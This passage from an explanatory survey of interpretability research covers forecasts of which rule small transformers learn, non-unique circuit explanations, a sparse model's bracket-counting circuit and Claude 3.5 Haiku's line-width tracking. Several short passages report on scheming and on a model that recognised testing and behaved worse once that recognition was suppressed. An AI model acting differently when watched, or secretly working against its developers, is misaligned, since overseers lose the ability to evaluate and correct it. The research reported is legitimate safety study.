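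Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had only detectors, 8 per cent had both and 2 per cent had neither. None of the hierarchical heads was in a first layer, which is consistent with the finding that one-layer models never learned the nested rule.

### Forecasting the rule

The equal-count rule depends only on the depth at the end of the string, while the nested rule depends on the depth at every position. One might therefore expect a model that tracks depth throughout familiar strings to follow the nested rule on new ones. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, predicting that any model with a hierarchical head would label most new strings false.

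This was correct for 96 per cent of the models that had such a head. However, only 68 per cent of the models that labelled most new strings false had one, so its absence was much less informative than its presence. The 96 per cent figure may also be high partly because only 2 per cent of the two-layer models leaned clearly towards counting.

A forecaster could also ignore the heads and use only how a model was trained, because the number of layers and the weight decay strongly affect which rule it learns. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues calculated how often each would rank a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing would score 0.5.

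| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out models | Models from a setting not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For settings the forecaster has already seen, knowing how a model was trained is more useful than knowing whether it has a hierarchical head. But for a new combination of layers and weight decay, the training details are almost useless, while knowing about the head still helps.

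The attention statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to depth, yet a standard prediction program that used them did slightly better than the heads. So making the forecast doesn't require understanding what the heads track. But the program had to learn from models whose behaviour on new strings was already known. The idea of depth gave researchers a reason to expect the nested rule before they had any such examples.

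### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Two rules fit the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentences, these are always the same word. The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

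This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that, at the point where the question begins, puts more than 20 per cent of its attention on the main auxiliary. It had to do so in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found such heads in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59 models, 76 per cent went on to favour the hierarchical rule, and the 59 included 85 per cent of all the models that favoured it.

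These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the hierarchical rule. Always predicting that rule would have been right for 67 per cent of the models. Predicting it only for models with the head would have been right for about 72 per cent, a small improvement. One possible reason is that the main auxiliary is also the first one in familiar sentences, so a head that only finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

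### Removing the heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule, disabling them should make a model worse at it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in each parenthesis model by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened the nested rule in models with negative-depth detectors but strengthened it in models with sign-matching heads, even though the two kinds of head are equally good signs that a model follows the rule. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

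A likely reason is that the test strings all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions with non-negative depth. In "())(" it attends to the first, second and fourth symbols and largely ignores the third, the only one that shows the string isn't nested. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads could be a side effect of learning the nested rule or could malfunction on new strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers like the first-symbol shortcut, because weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common.

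This reversal holds for heads the researchers classified by their attention on the new strings. The forecast used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those tended to weaken the nested rule, whatever their type. The two classifications overlap only partly, since a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became negative-depth detectors on new ones. The result therefore shows that a head can indicate a rule while weakening it, but it doesn't show that the forecast relied mainly on such heads.

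On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5 per cent on average. Across models, its effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits, similar to the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, that work on familiar strings but are less reliable on new ones.

There may be a simpler explanation. Familiar strings require only counting, which a head can do without any attention pattern. If opening parentheses contribute +1 and closing ones −1, a head that attends equally to all of them outputs d(n)/n, which is zero exactly when the counts are equal. Friedman and colleagues describe such a head as the first step of a hand-designed bracket-matching algorithm. Either way, someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have wrongly concluded that attention patterns hardly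 mattered to these models.

In the question-forming models, disabling the relevant heads changed the use of the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point and did not affect accuracy on familiar examples, so the heads seem neither to help nor to hinder there. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the parenthesis models "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

### Signs and causes

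In philosophy of science, realists think theories should describe what is really there, while instrumentalists ask only that theories predict what we observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They value the heads because the heads predict which rule a model will use, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism behind the nested rule. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be informative without gene editing. An early version of the work, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented it as a challenge to the view that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

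Hierarchical heads are a sign of the nested rule in the way that a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. Holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm, but people trust barometers because they have seen many storms. Li and colleagues could establish that the heads were a sign only because they had hundreds of comparable models and had tested them on new strings. The developer of a large language model usually has one model, or a few that differ in many ways. The sign also became less reliable when the number of layers or the weight decay changed, and a large language model differs from these small models far more than that. A causal account of a single model, such as the bracket-counting circuit in the next section, doesn't require many other models for comparison.

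This objection seems right for large models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be hard to repeat at scale. But interventions have a related weakness, since intervening on familiar strings gave little information about new ones. A forecaster has to test a causal account on the kind of input it is meant to make predictions about, and may not know in advance what kind that is.

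Population-based forecasts have also worked for image classifiers. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class of image and compared these circuits across visual styles. A classifier scores highly if its circuit for, say, "dog" stays the same from one style to another and remains distinct from its circuits for other classes:

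score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style. A common method that compares activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. The classifiers differed in architecture and training method. These differences might account for part of the correlation, as the training settings did for the parenthesis models. The score ranks whole models and doesn't identify which images a given model will get wrong.

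### Changing which rule a network learns

Researchers can also test their understanding of the two rules by trying to control which one a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this using the models of Li and colleagues. They relied on a theory that treats training as a form of Bayesian inference. If two solutions A and B fit the training data equally well, the theory implies that

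log of the odds of A over B ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the solution to work. Training should favour the solution with the lower λ, which leaves more room for the weights to vary.

The training data affect λ, so Wang and Murfet measured how each training string would change λ for models that followed each rule. Strings that were nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))", raised λ for the nested rule but hardly changed it for the equal-count rule. Adding more of these strings should therefore push networks towards the equal-count rule, even though both rules label the strings false and so the strings are not evidence for either rule.

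Wang and Murfet trained 100 new three-layer models on the altered data, and all 100 learned to count. On average they labelled only 0.4 per cent of the new strings false, compared with 31 per cent for models trained on the original data. To push models towards the nested rule, Wang and Murfet added another set of strings, with nearly equal counts, which raised the average to 49.7 per cent. They had expected the strings to do this by raising λ for equal-count, but the strings lowered λ for both rules, and more for the nested one.

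This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Wang and Murfet predicted the effect of a change before making the change. They still needed existing models whose rules they already knew, and their method predicts how often models will learn a rule rather than what one trained model will do.

### Simplified models on new data

The equal-count and nested rules describe a model's behaviour, and they can't be told apart on familiar strings because they give the same answers. Descriptions of a model's internal steps can have the same problem. For example, Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models made nearly the same predictions as the original models on familiar bracket patterns, but not on new ones.

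The way Friedman and colleagues simplified the models helps to explain this. In the original models, the first layer works out the depth at each position, and the second uses it to find the latest bracket that is still open. One simplification kept only a few directions of the vectors that steer this second step, and another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both were based on 1,000 training sequences. They preserved coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar patterns, but they blurred the exact depth.

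The training strings were at most ten levels deep. On deeper strings, the original models still matched about 75 per cent of the brackets. A version that kept eight directions made much the same mistakes as the original at depths seen in training, but it also failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Someone who used this version to estimate the original's limits would have underestimated them.

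Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models that complete code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested the models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest where the model needed one exact piece of earlier information, such as a name to repeat. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and 61 per cent in the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

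Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no such gap. The researchers suggest that other clues in real code also indicate which bracket comes next. They also suggest that including unfamiliar data when simplifying a model might reduce the gaps. But a forecaster would have to know which unfamiliar data to include, and the simplification could still drop a feature that varies little but matters for new inputs.

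### Many explanations for one network

Even without simplification, several incompatible accounts of a network may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such accounts in networks small enough to list the candidates. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

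Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, they then found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fit the neurons' values. This gives about 45,500 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its steps. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to every intervention exactly as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

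As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, since any candidate will do if they all make the same predictions. XOR has just four basic inputs, and every perfect circuit gets them all right, so the explanations can't disagree on any of them. The choice of explanation can matter when researchers can test only some of the inputs. Equal-count and nested both fit every familiar string, but choosing the wrong one gives the wrong prediction for every new string in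 the test.

Stricter tests can eliminate some of the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the output, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But when X is 1 and A is set to 0, the full model still returns 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A returns 0. Interventions on single parts therefore rule out both small circuits and leave only the one that contains A and B.

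Pretrained language models have similar redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their interchangeable circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which they take as a sign that the problem isn't limited to toy networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this redundancy in three models of between 1 and 2 billion weights, using two-step questions. One, about *The Lion King*, requires the model to identify Simba before answering "Scar". Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the two-step question. The model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

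The same procedure worked for 28 of 32 such questions across the three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions below a certain confidence level and 4 of the 13 above it. Yavuz chose that level after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

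In another experiment, Yavuz found that the choice of intervention can change the conclusion. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed them to answer, but they apparently carried no information about which city was right, so knowing their values would not have helped anyone predict the answer to a new question.

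## A bracket counter that fails on long lists

Li and colleagues needed hundreds of comparable models to predict how a parenthesis classifier would treat new strings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made similar predictions about a single model by working out one of its circuits. Circuits in ordinary language models are usually too tangled for this, so they trained models to have simpler ones. They used one model's circuit for closing lists in Python code to predict two kinds of input on which the model would make mistakes, and it made mistakes on both.

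### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly the whole residual stream. Many researchers think this allows superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues made this spreading difficult by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

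The models learned from Python code written by versions of GPT-4. The researchers made up 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model relied on it.

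The parts of these circuits are also much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 name circuit. Each part is one neuron or one channel (a single number in a vector), and each connection is one weight. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

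### Counting brackets by averaging

In the bracket task, the model has to close a list. A flat list such as "[4, 7" needs "]", and a nested list such as "4, 7" needs "". Gao and colleagues found that the model chooses between the two in three steps.

The embedding of an opening bracket first activates a channel that serves as an open-bracket detector. An attention head in layer 2 then attends almost equally to every token so far. If v_j is the detector's value at token j, the head's output after n tokens is therefore the average

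(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n) / n

Finally, a head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this average, using an attention sink. The sink is a fixed extra term in the calculation of the attention weights, which takes up attention but adds nothing to the output. If s_j is the head's attention score for token j, then

share of attention on the text = Σ exp(s_j) / (Σ exp(s_j) + exp(sink))

The scores rise with the average from layer 2. When they are far below the sink's score, the head outputs almost nothing and the model writes "]". When they are far above it, the head's output makes the model write "]]".

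The average measures how common opening brackets are in the text, so it works as a measure of nesting only when lists have similar lengths. An averaging head is enough for the parenthesis classifiers' equal-count rule, which only has to recognise zero. But to tell one level of nesting from two, the model needs the count itself, and dividing by the length distorts it.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the detector's value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

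| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one, so no other threshold would get both right. With these numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets would fail at 14 tokens or more, because 2/14 is about 0.14.

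### Two failures in the real model

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with "]". They ran the long lists through the full model as well as the circuit, which matters because the GPT-2 name circuit had solved prompts that were difficult for the full model. The errors on long lists also correlated with the strength of the channel that carries the average, as expected if dilution causes them.

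This is a stronger test of prediction than most of the earlier ones. The Pizza account correctly predicted which sums would fail, but only in a network that the researchers had altered. The bracket counter was intact, and the account of it predicted which wrong answer it would give, whereas a forecaster who always expected the right answer would have missed the error.

Many models do worse on long inputs, so someone who had never seen the circuit might still have guessed that long lists would cause trouble. That wouldn't have led them to expect the opposite error from brackets in a comment. Adding stray brackets to a long nested list would be a more decisive test. If dilution is the problem, the extra brackets should correct the model's error. With the invented numbers, five of them would raise the average from 2/40 to 7/45, or about 0.16, which is back above the threshold. If the model instead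 lost track of long lists, the extra brackets would not help.

The three-step account also omits some of what the model does. Attention heads in layer 3 repeat part of the counting and amplify the result, and a late MLP strengthens the final signal. After checking that simple linear substitutes could do most of what these parts do, the researchers removed them and rescaled the others to compensate. These simplifications hardly affect the direction of the predicted errors, but forecasting the exact length at which the model fails on a list would require the model's real values.

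Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces supposedly irrelevant values with ones from random training text, rather than with averages, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. One difficulty is that the strength of a signal often carries information. A channel in the bracket circuit has three levels, depending on whether the text is outside any list, inside a flat list or inside a nested one. Describing only when the channel is active would miss the difference between "]" and "]]".

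### The same failure in dense models

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse training. Knowing that dense models also count brackets by averaging would be more useful, because researchers could then study a sparse model to predict what a dense one will do. But dense models might fail on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training or attending less to distant brackets.

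Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, sets out five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The parts may do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, sit at similar positions, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Doing the same job is the minimum. A shared error shows only that the models' outputs are alike, which doesn't establish that their parts do the same job. To establish that, researchers would need to find a head in the dense model that averages an open-bracket signal and show that changing the head's output changes the model's answer.

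Trott's own experiment makes it more plausible that simple mechanisms recur. Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Such heads appeared in models of every size after roughly 1,000 training steps, though slightly earlier in the larger ones. Their positions varied more than their timing. Trott suggests that mechanisms are most likely to recur if they work directly on tokens and clearly help to predict the next one. Counting brackets in code fits this description fairly well. However, the experiment measured only where heads attend, which Trott notes isn't enough to establish what they do.

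Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each model into those of the other. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one, and passed the translated change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

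These experiments intervene inside the dense model, so they are better evidence of shared representations than a shared error is. But neither experiment involved brackets, and because training pushed the two models to match, the results don't show that separately trained models would match.

### What the circuits cost

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, taking about a day on each. They were "reasonably confident" about the bracket counter and surer about the string-closing circuit. They could only partly explain how the model does the third task, remembering whether a variable is a string or a set.

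They also knew which task they were investigating. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone might find it just by following connections. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. This limits how far such work can reveal unexpected failures, because researchers have to suspect that a behaviour is worth examining before they can find its circuit.

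The larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues have also not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and all their tasks are simple choices between two continuations.

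They conclude that their method can't fully explain frontier models, the most capable ones available, or produce readable replacements for them. They propose using it to build a series of readable models up to GPT-3's level, hoping that the same patterns recur in larger models. Another possibility is to train a sparse model that matches a frontier model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception.

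### The dispute over scale

Leo Gao, who led this work, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that different hypotheses about a model, such as whether or not it is scheming (secretly working against its developers), can predict the same outward behaviour. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, including in untested situations and on future systems that differ from today's.

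Gao accepts that sparse training can't itself scale to frontier models and that full understanding may be impossible. The plan is to work in stages, so that researchers would learn from a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1 how to build one at the level of GPT-2. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the two dozen attention heads in the GPT-2 name circuit with the half-dozen channels and neurons that now explain a behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because researchers trained the models it explains to be simple. Gao mentions this difference but expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models.

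A commenter on Gao's essay objects that being certain of any answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. That would take about as much detail as the model itself contains. The commenter adds that even less certain answers are hard to defend, because models compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers.

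Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now also doubts that complete accounts are a realistic goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They say this goal still seems "far out of reach" and that the field's practical successes have come from partial understanding.

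Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in standard tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signal for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They could run this test without a full account of how the model decides what to do.

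Nanda, Engels and colleagues also describe one of their own failed forecasts. They had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few features, ideally readable ones. They expected classifiers built on these features to be more reliable than others on unfamiliar data, but on the whole they weren't, so readable parts don't guarantee good generalisation. The result is only indirect evidence against using learned algorithms to predict what models do, since a list of active features doesn't describe how the model combines them. The team doesn't argue that others should stop pursuing complete accounts.

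In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further and recommend spending less on mechanistic work. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to omit most of that information. They expect such an explanation to omit unusual cases especially, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite DeepMind's analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model. The researchers took months to find the parts involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

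The bracket counter, which Gao and colleagues published six months later, is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. Researchers used a short account to find unusual cases that an ordinary test of list-closing could easily have missed. The account worked because it included the right details; the even shorter "the model counts opening brackets" predicts only the failure with the comment, since the length of the list would not affect a true count.

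But the objection is still serious for large models, where nobody knows in advance which details matter and an explanation of one behaviour might have thousands of parts. Gao and colleagues themselves say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is urgency, since newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and developers may therefore catch fewer problems by reading what they write. The change shows what the team considers most useful now, but it doesn't settle whether those mechanisms can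 be fully understood.

### Simpler parts in existing models

The cost of sparse training would matter less if researchers could find equally simple circuits in dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this by rewriting the weights of a finished model. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

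W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Researchers can keep or remove these units one at a time, as they would neurons.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. On tasks such as choosing the right name, their circuits matched the performance of rival methods' circuits with fewer connections, and fitting the new matrices took less than 1 per cent as much data. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but then had to train the new matrices' nonzero entries further.

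This removes much of the extra computation that Gao and colleagues reported. However, one matrix is a small part of a model with 27 billion weights, and the researchers tested the circuits on prompts from the same tasks they had used to find them. The results therefore don't show whether these circuits would reveal failures on new kinds of input, as the bracket counter did.

Other researchers argue that a dense model's own neurons are already simple enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90 per cent of these units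 in Qwen3-32B, another open model, have one main function. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

Work at Anthropic partly supports this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

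Some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable. In the model they tested for sparsity, keeping only the most active 7.8 per cent of the neurons in use raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in loss. Within the Gemma 3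 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would therefore involve many more parts in a larger model, even if every part were readable.

Readable neurons would also not show the most important step in the bracket counter. One channel detects opening brackets and another signals the end of a nested list, but the counter fails on long lists because the attention head between them divides by the number of tokens. Someone who had correctly labeled only the two channels would have no reason to expect this failure.

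## How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when a line of text is full

Gao and colleagues found the bracket counter in a small model they had trained to be readable. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model that had not been trained that way. They first explained one output on one prompt, then found an algorithm for a whole class of texts.

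Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model that continues such a text has to break lines correctly, producing a newline token wherever the next word would not fit. People can see when a line is full, but a language model receives only a series of tokens, without explicit information about how many characters each one has or where the right-hand margin is.

The main example is a three-line prompt with a limit of 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters, including the space before it, and end at character 51, so the line should break. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the line described element 50, the next word would be "tin", which would end at character 46 and fit.

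### A graph for one prompt

Gurnee and colleagues first drew an attribution graph for this prompt. Such a graph includes the internal steps between the input and the output, which attribution scores leave out.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of these features are easy to label, such as one that is active on the word "digital". With the second network in place of the MLPs, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the calculation:

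input to feature t = Σ over s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the features with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

In the graph for the aluminum prompt, some features represent the width of the previous line and others represent the position in the current line. Together they activate features for the distance to the line's limit. These combine with features for the expected word "aluminum" to activate a late feature, which raises the newline's logit and lowers the logit for "aluminum".

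The sums are exact only because the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They record where every attention head attended and keep those patterns fixed, and they correct the second network's errors. Without these corrections, the second network for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. On another prompt, the attention patterns and corrections would be different. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and departs from it further away. The gradient of max at (3, 7) had the same limitation.

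Fixing the attention patterns can also hide the most important step. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the first "Sally" led to the answer, but not that an attention head found it by matching the two "Aunts". For the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used a method that attributes attention to pairs of features. The strongest pair was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current character count is 35–50".

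Prompts with the same answer can have quite different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. By contrast, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, including toxicity and sentiment, and finds that they share a core but differ at the periphery. The features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is some evidence of a common mechanism, but a random feature is a very weak baseline.

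### Weights that apply to every prompt

One way to go beyond a single prompt is to ignore the activations and read the connections between features directly. Each feature writes a fixed vector to the residual stream and reads along a fixed direction, so part of the connection between two features is the same for every input:

general weight from s to t = (vector that s writes) · (direction that t reads)

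Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, many had no clear relation to games.

They got more readable results by taking into account how often features occur together:

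adjusted weight = general weight × average of (a_s × a_t) / average of a_t

where a_s and a_t are the two activations, averaged over a large body of text. But this discards connections through which one feature keeps another switched off, because those two features are rarely active together. It also leaves out connections that run through attention heads.

The adjustment is also less reliable for predicting behaviour on unusual inputs. It gives a weight of zero to any pair of features that never occur together in the sample, but a new kind of input might activate both. Connections that look like noise in ordinary text could then affect the output.

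Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they considered only features active in a narrow task, such as adding two-digit numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a single task, looking at how its features change from text to text.

### The same task at 28 widths

The researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. They then plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters since the last newline.

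Ten features formed a series, each active over its own range of character counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Two of them, active at roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters, had appeared in the aluminum graph. Before making these plots, the researchers had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and couldn't tell what distinguished them.

The graph was still necessary. An earlier attempt to understand the task with only probes and interventions had failed because the researchers didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't expected Haiku to store the line width only at newline tokens.

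The ten features are pieces of a single curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 vectors. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these vectors. In the six-dimensional space, the vectors lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks partly like a helix.

A curve is useful because attention heads compare vectors by multiplying them. Suppose the count i and the line width k were stored as lengths along a straight line. The comparison would then give i × k, which is 42 × 50 = 2,100 for a line that is nearly full and 60 × 120 = 7,200 for one that is half empty. A high score would therefore not mean that the line was nearly full. If both numbers are angles on a circle, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount before multiplying, which gives

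score = cos(w(k − i − ε))

where w is the angle for one character. If w is small enough, the score is highest when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the width. The modular addition network used the same trigonometry to compare a sum with each possible answer. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, and its extra bends help to keep neighbouring counts apart.

### Counting from the last newline

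To explain how a head could count characters, Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised one. It puts a fixed share α of its attention on each token since the last newline and the rest on the newline itself, which adds nothing to the output. If the tokens have c₁, c₂, …, c_n characters, the output is

α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n)

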